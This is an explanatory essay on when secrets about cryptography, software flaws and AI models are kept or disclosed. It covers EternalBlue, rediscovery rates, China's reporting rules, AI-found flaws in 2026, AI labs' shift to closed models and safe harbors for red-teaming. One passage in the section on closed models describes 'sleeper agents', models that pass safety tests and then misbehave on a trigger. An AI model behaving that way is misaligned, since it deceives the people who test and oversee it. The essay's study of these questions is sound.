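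The NSA still used secret ciphers of its own for some especially sensitive purposes, and it had to approve every product that used AES to protect classified information. It could use public and secret ciphers side by side, which most countries cannot do as well because they have far fewer cryptographers.

By 2023 nobody had published a practical attack on the full AES, though two AI companies announced weaknesses in unnamed encryption methods in December 2026. ETSI cited AES when it finally released the TETRA ciphers. Its spokesperson said in Land Mobile's *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms* that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public ones now widely protect government networks.

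### How long the secrets lasted

In 1970 the Defense Science Board guessed that a closely guarded secret lasts about five years. Cocks's method stayed secret for less than three and a half years, differential cryptanalysis for about 16, TEA1 for about 26, and the ownership of Crypto AG for 50.

Anyone keeping a mathematical discovery secret could neither prevent nor predict its rediscovery by others. Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret longer than public-key encryption because so few people outside governments were designing and breaking ciphers in the 1970s and early 1980s. If there had been as many public researchers then as there were by the AES contest, it might have stayed secret for only a few years.

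Mathematical analysis could not reveal who owned Crypto AG. That secret depended on a few people keeping quiet, and the full story came out only when journalists obtained the agencies' internal histories. Secrets of this kind can last for decades, although the Soviet Union and China guessed enough to protect themselves.

TEA1 was inside millions of radios, any of which a competent team could take apart. Its weakness probably stayed hidden for so long more because researchers took little interest than because of ETSI's precautions. The American cable suggests that some governments knew of the weakness at least seventeen years before most users did. The 26 years are therefore how long it was hidden from the people it endangered, and their enemies may have known of it earlier.

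These figures leave out any secrets that agencies still hold, so the typical cryptographic secret may last longer than they suggest.

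## Keeping or disclosing software flaws, 2000 to 2026

The CIA could leave faults in Crypto AG's machines because American forces did not depend on them. This is seldom possible with ordinary software. Government offices in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have all used Microsoft Windows, so an agency that finds a flaw in Windows has a way into its rivals' computers, but its own country's are vulnerable too.

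The agency can tell Microsoft, which will issue a patch, a repair that users install. That protects people in its own country and also its rivals. Or the agency can say nothing and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a computer. Specialists call a flaw without a public patch a zero-day, because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. The agency can use a zero-day until somebody else reports it or a routine software change happens to remove it. In the meantime, a rival may find the same flaw and use it too.

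### When disclosure helps defenders

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, tried to work out when disclosing a weakness makes people safer. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from the contradiction between the programmers' slogan that "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' slogan that "loose lips sink ships."

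Swire argued that each slogan suits different conditions. Disclosure helps when defenders would learn a lot from it and attackers would learn little, as supporters of open-source software usually assume. Supporters of military secrecy assume the opposite, that the enemy would learn a lot and their own side already knows the information. When both attackers and defenders would learn a lot, it may be best to tell a limited group.

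Hiding a defence works best against the first attack. It works less well the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt and the more they tell each other. Someone who wants to break into Windows can buy a copy and attack it at home as often as they like without risk, so a software company gains less from hiding its weaknesses than an army does from hiding a minefield. But Swire thought secrecy very useful in surveillance, where the target may never learn that anyone is watching. The same applies to a spy agency's zero-day, at least until a victim notices it. Swire's model ranks its factors only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so it doesn't settle any particular case.

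In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson asked whether opening a whole system to inspection helps attackers more than defenders. He had first proved in 2002 that, under ideal assumptions, it helps both equally.

Testers find the easiest faults first, so a large program improves more and more slowly. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour exposes another fault is about *K/t*, where *K* depends on how well the programmers wrote the code. If hiding the source code, the version that people can read, makes every fault λ times harder to find, the defenders' *t* hours achieve only what *t*/λ hours would have achieved with it. More faults remain, and someone with the source code would find one at a rate of λ*K/t*. But the attacker doesn't have the source code either and works λ times more slowly, so the rate is *K/t* again.

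An owner can gain an advantage over attackers by letting its own staff test with the source code and denying it to everyone else. The attacker's rate then falls to *K*/(λ*t*). A government that examines its systems thoroughly in private hopes for this advantage. Anderson expected it to be small for commercial products, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees.

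The proof assumes that faults are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that the maker repairs each one immediately. Anderson gave more than a dozen reasons why real systems differ. Several favour openness. Outsiders who want to break a product usually test it harder than evaluators paid by the maker, and makers often delay a repair until publicity forces them to act. One company he warned before publishing spent the whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Other reasons count against openness. Volunteers find testing boring, and few of them would study an obscure piece of code as closely as an enemy government might. He also noted that the American government liked to hear about some flaws first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

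Attackers have the advantage when a program has a very large number of obscure faults. Anderson imagined a program with a million faults, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about a thousand faults, and the chance that these include the one the attacker found is roughly one in a thousand.

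The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that if faults are plentiful, fixing one hardly makes a program safer, while announcing it makes every unpatched computer easy to attack. He also wrote that there was no good evidence that embarrassment made companies write safer software.

There is better evidence that publicity leads software makers to repair flaws sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers. Disclosure made a maker 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers of open-source software released patches faster than others, and severe flaws were patched sooner than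 less severe ones.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the raw figures and questioned whether publicity had sped up patches. A raw plot can mislead if people tend to report the worst flaws privately, since makers fix those fastest. But a statistical adjustment can also miss differences between publicly and privately reported flaws, so the 29-day figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

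Arora and colleagues also compared telling the public about a flaw with telling only the software's maker. A spy agency that keeps a zero-day tells neither. How long the secret is likely to last matters much more for that decision.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The best evidence on secret flaws comes from a private exploit-building group that let the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examine its records. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016. From the 127 with usable dates, they estimated that the underlying flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

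Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last. Flaws in open-source programs had an estimated life of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years in closed programs, a difference well within the margin of error. This is the result expected from Anderson's theorem, although the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an agency that threw out publicly known flaws once a year would lose 5.76 percent of its stockpile in the median year. With a check every 90 days, it would lose less than 1 percent per check. Over the full 14 years, the loss was 40 percent. A government could therefore quote the study accurately and call the overlap either tiny or large, depending on the period it chose.

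Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different people reported the same serious flaw in four open-source projects. Their first version, from July 2017, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year. Within weeks they found two mistakes, which Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get*. Many of the duplicate reports for Google's Chrome browser had come from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also withdrew a suggestion that rediscovery of flaws the American government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days attackers used each year.

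The October revision covered 2,679 flaws and found an overall rate of 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for the Firefox browser and 21.9 percent for Google's Android phone system. Outsiders can repeat this count because most of the records are public, but nobody outside RAND can do so for the exploit group's flaws, which are still secret.

If a flaw has the same chance *r* of rediscovery every year, its chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over the 6.9 years that RAND's average flaw lasted, the published rates imply the following:

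| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Chance over 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 33% |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 55% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four projects | 61% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 82% |

The withdrawn rates of 15 and 20 percent would have given 67 and 79 percent.

The first row is probably too low, even on RAND's own evidence. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life of a flaw, 6.9 years, from a model with a constant risk of discovery. In that model, about 63 percent of flaws have become public after 6.9 years, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 13.5 percent, close to the overall figure from Herr and colleagues. At least part of the gap between this rate and the first row arises because RAND's yearly figure is a median and RAND's stockpile includes flaws of uncertain status and flaws removed by software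 rewrites, all of which the model leaves out.

For the other rows, Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month, and in Chrome only 10 of 195 came after six months. Flaws that survive the first few months may be harder to find than average, which would make the compounded figures too high. The records also miss some rediscoveries. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL credited only one.

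Governments would most like to know how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that RAND instead measured how often flaws became public. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret teams could be higher than that rate, because the teams use similar methods and want similar things, or lower, because each stops looking once it has a few ways into a target.

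Keeping secret flaws usable is also expensive. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that maintaining at least five working weapons would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. Mobile phone software in their sample received a minor update every 20 days on average, and any update can disable an exploit.

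All this favours using a flaw for a limited time over storing it indefinitely. Even at the Android rate, nearly four flaws in five would survive the first year, and one team of exploit developers told RAND that its customers were satisfied with an exploit that lasted 12 months. An agency that disclosed its flaws after a year or two would keep much of their value and avoid most of the accumulated risk. To do this, the agency must be willing to give up exploits that still work, and the NSA was unwilling to give up its most famous one.

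### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The flaw was Microsoft's accident, unlike the weakness in Dual_EC, which the NSA had apparently designed. The exploit could take over a machine across a network without its user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Former officials told the newspaper that it had produced extraordinary intelligence and that some of them had worried about what would happen if it got out.

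In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Early in 2017, after learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published one of the tools, EternalBlue, on 14 April. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. The attack disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. Estimates of the damage run from $4 billion to $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

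On 27 June Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue was only partly responsible, because NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to enter computers that had the patch.

Rediscovery rates would not have predicted this, because the NSA lost the exploit to theft. Agencies can also lose an exploit by using it, since it has to run on the target's computer, where the target may be able to copy it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had probably copied them after observing an American attack.

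Earlier disclosure might not have protected every computer. Microsoft patched a similar flaw in October 2008, and within weeks a worm called Conficker was using the flaw to infect millions of computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Rescorla's warning fits that case well. WannaCry also struck after a patch was available, in its case two months after. But if Microsoft had fixed the EternalBlue flaw in 2012, many of the computers in use in 2017 would have come with the fix installed.

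Nobody outside the government can weigh five years of intelligence against this damage. The NSA received the intelligence, while hospitals, shipping companies and drug makers suffered most of the damage. An agency in that position has a weak incentive to disclose a flaw in time.

### How the United States decides

American agencies are supposed to settle such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from around 2010. The White House published its current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Officials from about ten departments and agencies consider how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it would be for intelligence or police work. They vote if they cannot agree. If they decide to keep a flaw secret, they must review that decision each year.

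The departments of Commerce, Energy and the Treasury have seats on the review board, so intelligence agencies don't decide alone whether to disclose a flaw. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with foreign governments or companies that sell exploits can exempt a flaw from review.

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. EternalBlue was evidently not among them. The percentage is not very informative, because one flaw in every version of Windows can matter more than a hundred in rarely used programs. The first public count under the wider process, for the 2023 fiscal year, listed 39 flaws that the government had disclosed, including ten that officials had already considered in an earlier year, but left out how many they had decided to keep.

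Herr and colleagues noted that one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak had already been found elsewhere and patched. They warned against reading much into this, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock had leaked. The officials who vote on whether to disclose flaws presumably have the full list and could calculate a rediscovery rate from it. They could publish that rate without describing any of the flaws, and it would be more useful to outsiders than the number of flaws disclosed.

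### China's reporting rules

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws they discover in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a patch is ready, and may not publish programs made to exploit it.

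Parts of the Chinese rules resemble normal practice elsewhere. Most Western researchers also wait for a patch before publishing a flaw, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours. But the European duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while the Chinese duty extends to flaws that may be unknown to anyone else, often before a patch exists.

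Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, some of which work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This sharing makes it easy for spies to see a flaw before its maker has fixed it, though it doesn't prove that they use any particular flaw.

The best-known test of the rules involved Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of products. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, that an attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record a certain line of text. Details became public on 9 December, before most users had a patch. The network company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks as early as 1 December.

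The ministry said it had learned of the flaw on 9 December, and not from Alibaba Cloud. Later that month it suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The penalty was mild, and its legal basis was unclear, since Log4j was not Alibaba's product and the rules only encourage outside researchers to report what they find. But other Chinese companies could see that reporting a flaw to the software's maker first, as Chen had done, might get them into trouble.

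China's intelligence service had influenced the publication of flaws long before 2021. It runs the China National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws for Chinese users. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that this database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, taking 13 days on average compared with 33, but was often much slower to publish flaws especially useful to attackers. In one case, a Chinese hacking group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Office during the delay. After Recorded Future published its findings, the database changed the dates on nearly all the suspicious entries so that the delays no longer showed.

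The changed dates are strong evidence that someone was trying to hide delays. The delays gained China little, because foreign targets could already read about the flaws in public English-language sources, but they left Chinese companies that relied on the official database uninformed.

There is better evidence that Chinese spies benefited from flaws Chinese researchers found. In 2018 China stopped its researchers from entering hacking contests abroad, and that November a new contest in Chengdu, the Tianfu Cup, awarded a prize for an exploit that took over an iPhone. Apple patched the flaw two months later. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that, according to American intelligence, Chinese agencies had used the exploit in the meantime to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

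It is harder to say whether the 2021 rules added to this. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* described a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days and cited the rules as a likely reason. Google's security researchers later attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024. Those numbers don't show a steady rise, but they include only attacks that someone detected and traced, so a more careful attacker would appear less often.

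Chinese security companies have lost some access to foreign information about software flaws because China requires companies to report flaws to the government, and foreigners assumed that anything they shared would reach the state. Microsoft gives selected security companies early warning of the flaws it is about to patch so that they can protect their customers. In July 2025, Chinese groups broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Microsoft investigated whether the early warnings had leaked. It then stopped giving sample attack code to participants in countries with such reporting requirements.

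China's disclosure rules have probably given it some useful exploits, and perhaps a clearer view of weaknesses in its own products. There is little sign that they have made Chinese software safer or more attractive to foreign buyers. The rules may not have slowed repairs much, because researchers can still report flaws to the maker, even a foreign one.

### What AI changes

All the rediscovery rates above come from a period when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. In 2026, AI models began to do this work in bulk. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 software flaws recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's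 *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

Clubic also reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws would roughly double, from fewer than 700 of the 2025 total to 1,400 of 100,000.

A state that keeps zero-days must now expect faster rediscovery, since its rivals and the software's makers can run similar models over the same code. If AI doubled the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found, from 12.7 to 25.4 percent a year, others would find half of a stockpile in under two and a half years instead of about five. The true effect could be larger, because two people using the same model are more likely to find the same flaw than two experts with different habits. An agency with a good model can also replace a lost exploit more easily. Both changes reduce the value of keeping any single flaw.

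Disclosure has become less effective too, because people can't repair flaws as fast as models find them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found, including through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent were marked as fixed. Some of the other reports were probably recent, and maintainers don't always record a repair, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who cannot read hundreds of reports.

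Anderson's proof assumed that makers fix every fault immediately, and a backlog of this size is far from meeting that assumption. Arora's 29-day figure came from companies that could work faster and did so under pressure, but publicity won't help much when a maintainer is already working as fast as possible. Each report of an unrepaired flaw is also a secret that someone could steal, as the Shadow Brokers stole the NSA's. Any central list of these reports, including the vulnerability clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 provides for, would therefore need especially good protection.

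Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, and privately reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build an exploit before websites could install the patches. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

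By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of large-scale attacks. The maintainers had patches to release because the researchers had told them first, and the alarm probably made website owners install them faster than usual. Most of the thousands of flaws pending in Anthropic's ledger will never get that much attention. If a government had been secretly using either PHP flaw, the flaw would have lost much of its value within days because of an audit that a small team could now carry out with commercial models.

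## How AI laboratories moved from open publication to closed models, 2019 to 2025

In the 2010s, AI researchers at universities and companies commonly published their code and the data they used to compare systems. The American laboratory OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019, when it released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of English. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse.

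### GPT-2's nine-month release

The smallest version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In 2019 OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. During this period its staff watched online forums for misuse, and researchers at four academic institutions studied the model under contract. The researchers had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and needed the company's approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

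OpenAI also chose these testers itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose testers, so that they wouldn't fear losing access over unflattering results. It also suggested federal auditors.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found little sign that any of them could do much with it. This was reassuring about amateurs but less so about governments, several of which had experimented with the model and whose activities OpenAI could not easily observe. It is also unclear whether the delay prevented misuse or the danger had been small all along.

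The delay did give researchers time to learn about the model. A team at Cornell University, for example, found that as the model got larger, its ability to fool readers improved by less and less, which made the full version look less alarming.

But in August, before the nine months were up, two recent master's graduates of Brown University published a model similar to the full version, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. OpenAI accepted that secrecy could not last once it had described the smaller version. In a later staged release, in 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

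### Weaknesses that are harder to patch

Both sides in the GPT-2 argument borrowed their ideas from software security. OpenAI called its delayed release of the model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", while critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that both sides relied too much on the comparison with software security.

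"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" examines whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a finding they would have made anyway or can't use. Those who gain most can apply the finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Defenders benefit only if a good defence exists and can easily be distributed to everyone at risk.

Software flaws usually meet those conditions, because patches are quick to write and easy to distribute. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found a flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using a master key.

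Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which is normally useful and which nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes might help, but attackers can use it to select the fakes it misses, and checking every call would require a lot of surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

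They also answered the argument that withholding a model achieves little because others will soon replicate it. A government may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but many less capable wrongdoers can't. And if every researcher publishes because they expect someone else to do so soon, that expectation will prove correct. They therefore advised researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

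Shevlane and Dafoe give a good reason not to assume that openness always helps defenders. Their argument doesn't settle whether to publish, because they left out the wider benefits of open science. They also focused on deliberate misuse and discussed defects in the technology only in an appendix, where they noted that researchers can fix such defects directly. The developer of a closed model can change it for every customer at once, much as a website's owner can. Their argument therefore supports withholding a dangerous model or method more than it supports silence about a model's faults.

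### The GPT-4 report

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* announced a much stronger model, which scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI withheld the model's size, which it had published for every version of GPT-2. It also withheld the architecture, the hardware and amount of computing, the construction of the training data and the training method. It gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

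OpenAI still gave rivals useful information when it disclosed that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. It plotted computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which hid the actual amount. Rivals could conclude that a huge investment would probably pay off, as countries could once they knew an atomic bomb would work, but they would have to work out the methods for themselves.

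OpenAI also promised independent auditing, and said it would give more technical detail to outsiders who could advise it on how much to reveal. It evidently thought it could hide its methods from competitors without hiding everything from testers.

Secrecy about training was widespread by 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, cites an index that scored 14 developers on transparency in 2024. Developers averaged 31 percent for disclosure about reducing risks and 15 percent for disclosure about their models' effects in use. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average.

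Chinese companies kept up fairly well without the details OpenAI withheld. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who, after DeepSeek's success, put them only seven to ten months behind. The gap might have been smaller if OpenAI had published everything.

### The security case for closure

By 2025 the best models were often unavailable outside the laboratories that built them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it was withholding another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Companies had always tested models internally before release, but they now had another reason to wait, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a laboratory if its competitors don't have it.

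Such a model is also worth stealing. A leading training run cost nearly $1 billion and needed chips that American export controls tried to keep out of China. A thief who copied the finished weights would avoid both obstacles. Stealing an unreleased model could bring the thief level with the leader, whereas stealing one already on sale would only narrow the gap. If the stolen model could do AI research, it would also speed up work on the next one. China builds power stations and data centres so quickly that it might be able to run such a model on a larger scale than its owner could. The Cipher Brief adds that Chinese companies could distil a stolen model into cheaper ones and undercut American companies abroad.

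The danger of theft was real. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained details of how its researchers designed models. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

A rival can use published methods without stealing anything. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and every Chinese competitor could build on it. On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, publication most helps engineers who can apply a new method quickly even when they didn't invent it, and China has such engineers. An American laboratory that publishes a better training method may therefore lose its advantage within months. The Chinese military already uses American open models, according to The Cipher Brief.

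This is a strong case for guarding weights and training methods, but a much weaker one for keeping out testers. Giving testers access to unreleased models carries some risk, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that each additional partner made a leak more likely. But both of these opinion pieces on theft argued that the government should know more about hidden models. AI Frontiers proposed that CAISI test them earlier in their development. The Cipher Brief warned that Chinese hackers might learn more about them than American officials knew.

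Models kept inside a laboratory can also have hidden faults. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests and then misbehave when a particular trigger appears. If a saboteur planted one inside a laboratory, only the laboratory's own staff would have a chance of noticing. The staff might also be using the model to help train its successor, which could inherit the fault.

### The defence case for openness

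Some defence researchers thought the Pentagon would benefit from more openness. Léveillé (2019), in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, proposed that it publish its algorithms and much of its data while keeping their intended uses secret. He pointed to a 2017 contest to recognise objects in photographs, in which 29 of 38 entries were more than 95 percent accurate. When so many teams are close to the best result, he argued, an enemy gains little from one more published algorithm, and a secret team is unlikely to do much better than everyone else. He added that outsiders could test the Pentagon's algorithms by attacking them before an enemy did.

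He cited the GPT-2 replica as evidence that most AI secrets don't last. This evidence was more persuasive in 2019, when a small team could rent the computing power to build a replica. Few organisations can spend $1 billion on building one to find out whether a secret is still worth keeping.

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a later paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a case for open-weight models that depends less on how close the competitors are. It argues that these models would give the Pentagon more suppliers. Military models need retraining as conditions change, and any competent company can retrain an open one. With a closed model, the Pentagon might depend on the original developer for as long as it used the system. The US Army had already faced this problem with hardware. It turned down an aircraft bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper and chose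 a company that would hand over all the technical data needed for maintenance.

The military could also run an open model on its own secure computers, and more people could look for its faults. CSIS notes that the armed forces already rely on open software. Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites use systems derived from Linux, which anyone can read and modify.

Linux shows that a military can depend on software its enemies can study. It is weaker evidence that openness helps people find faults in AI models, because programmers can read Linux line by line, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Even for ordinary software, RAND's exploit records showed that secret flaws lasted about as long in open programs as in closed ones. CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to measure the costs. Its strongest argument is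 the one about suppliers, because it would hold even if outsiders never found a fault.

### The dispute over independent testing

Anyone studying a closed model needs an account with its developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven companies and found that their terms of service ruled out much safety research. Testing whether a model will produce forbidden material usually means asking for it, which the terms prohibit. A company could respond by suspending the researcher's account or even suing.

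Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but one case was public. Midjourney suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. It did so repeatedly, without warning or refund.

The threat also led some researchers to pick milder problems or share their results only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama 2, because they could download it and had no account to lose. Longpre et al. based these observations on informal talks with colleagues, and acknowledged that this left out anyone the rules had already deterred. Nobody knows how much research the terms prevented, though outsiders did publish many jailbreaks in those years.

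"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. The legal safe harbor was a promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed normal rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbor was a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers vetted by universities or non-profit groups, or at least to give suspended researchers a proper appeal. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

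Companies were reasonably worried because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on what people did with the results, so a criminal could not claim it afterwards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) went further and claimed that wider testing would add no safety risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since some adversaries would find the flaws later or not at all, and anyone could use a jailbreak published too early until the developer blocked it.

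The California report took up the proposal in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues claimed three strengths for third-party evaluation over testing by a developer's own staff or its contractors:

- **Scale:** Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs.
- **Diversity:** People from other countries, professions and backgrounds notice things that developers miss.
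- **Independence:** Testers with no commercial ties to a company have less reason to please it.

Earlier research most clearly supports the claim about diversity, because outsiders had found that safeguards failed in languages with little training data. The claim about scale is less convincing by itself, since thousands of people with ordinary accounts may all be testing the same model with only surface-level access. Longpre and colleagues had noted that rigorous work often needs deeper access, which closed developers rarely give. Independence makes testers more credible but doesn't make them more skilled. Bommasani had also helped write the original safe harbor proposal, so the report wasn't a new endorsement of it.

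Bommasani and colleagues wrote that computer security "strongly suggests" secrecy will not work for AI. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against borrowing from computer security in this way, but the comparison is more defensible here because the report concerned faults in models rather than new methods for building them. The report also recommended telling those who could repair a fault before telling the public. That may mean telling several companies, because a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

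### How far the companies moved

OpenAI made the first concession before the open letter appeared. After seeing a draft of Longpre's proposal, it extended its protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, though it left the limits unclear. According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies said they would not change their policies until the government required them to.

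The general terms had changed little by late 2025. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would still prohibit research into breaking a model's safeguards, and found no changes by January. A separate promise such as OpenAI's may protect some of this research, but researchers have to find it and may be unsure whether it applies.

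In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbor that its customers could adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from the adopting company's terms and promises no legal action over it. It suggests that copying a system to build a competing product is not good faith, so a company could allow outside testing and still forbid distillation. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) named no AI laboratory among the adopters.

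Companies have been more willing to work with testers they choose. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers.

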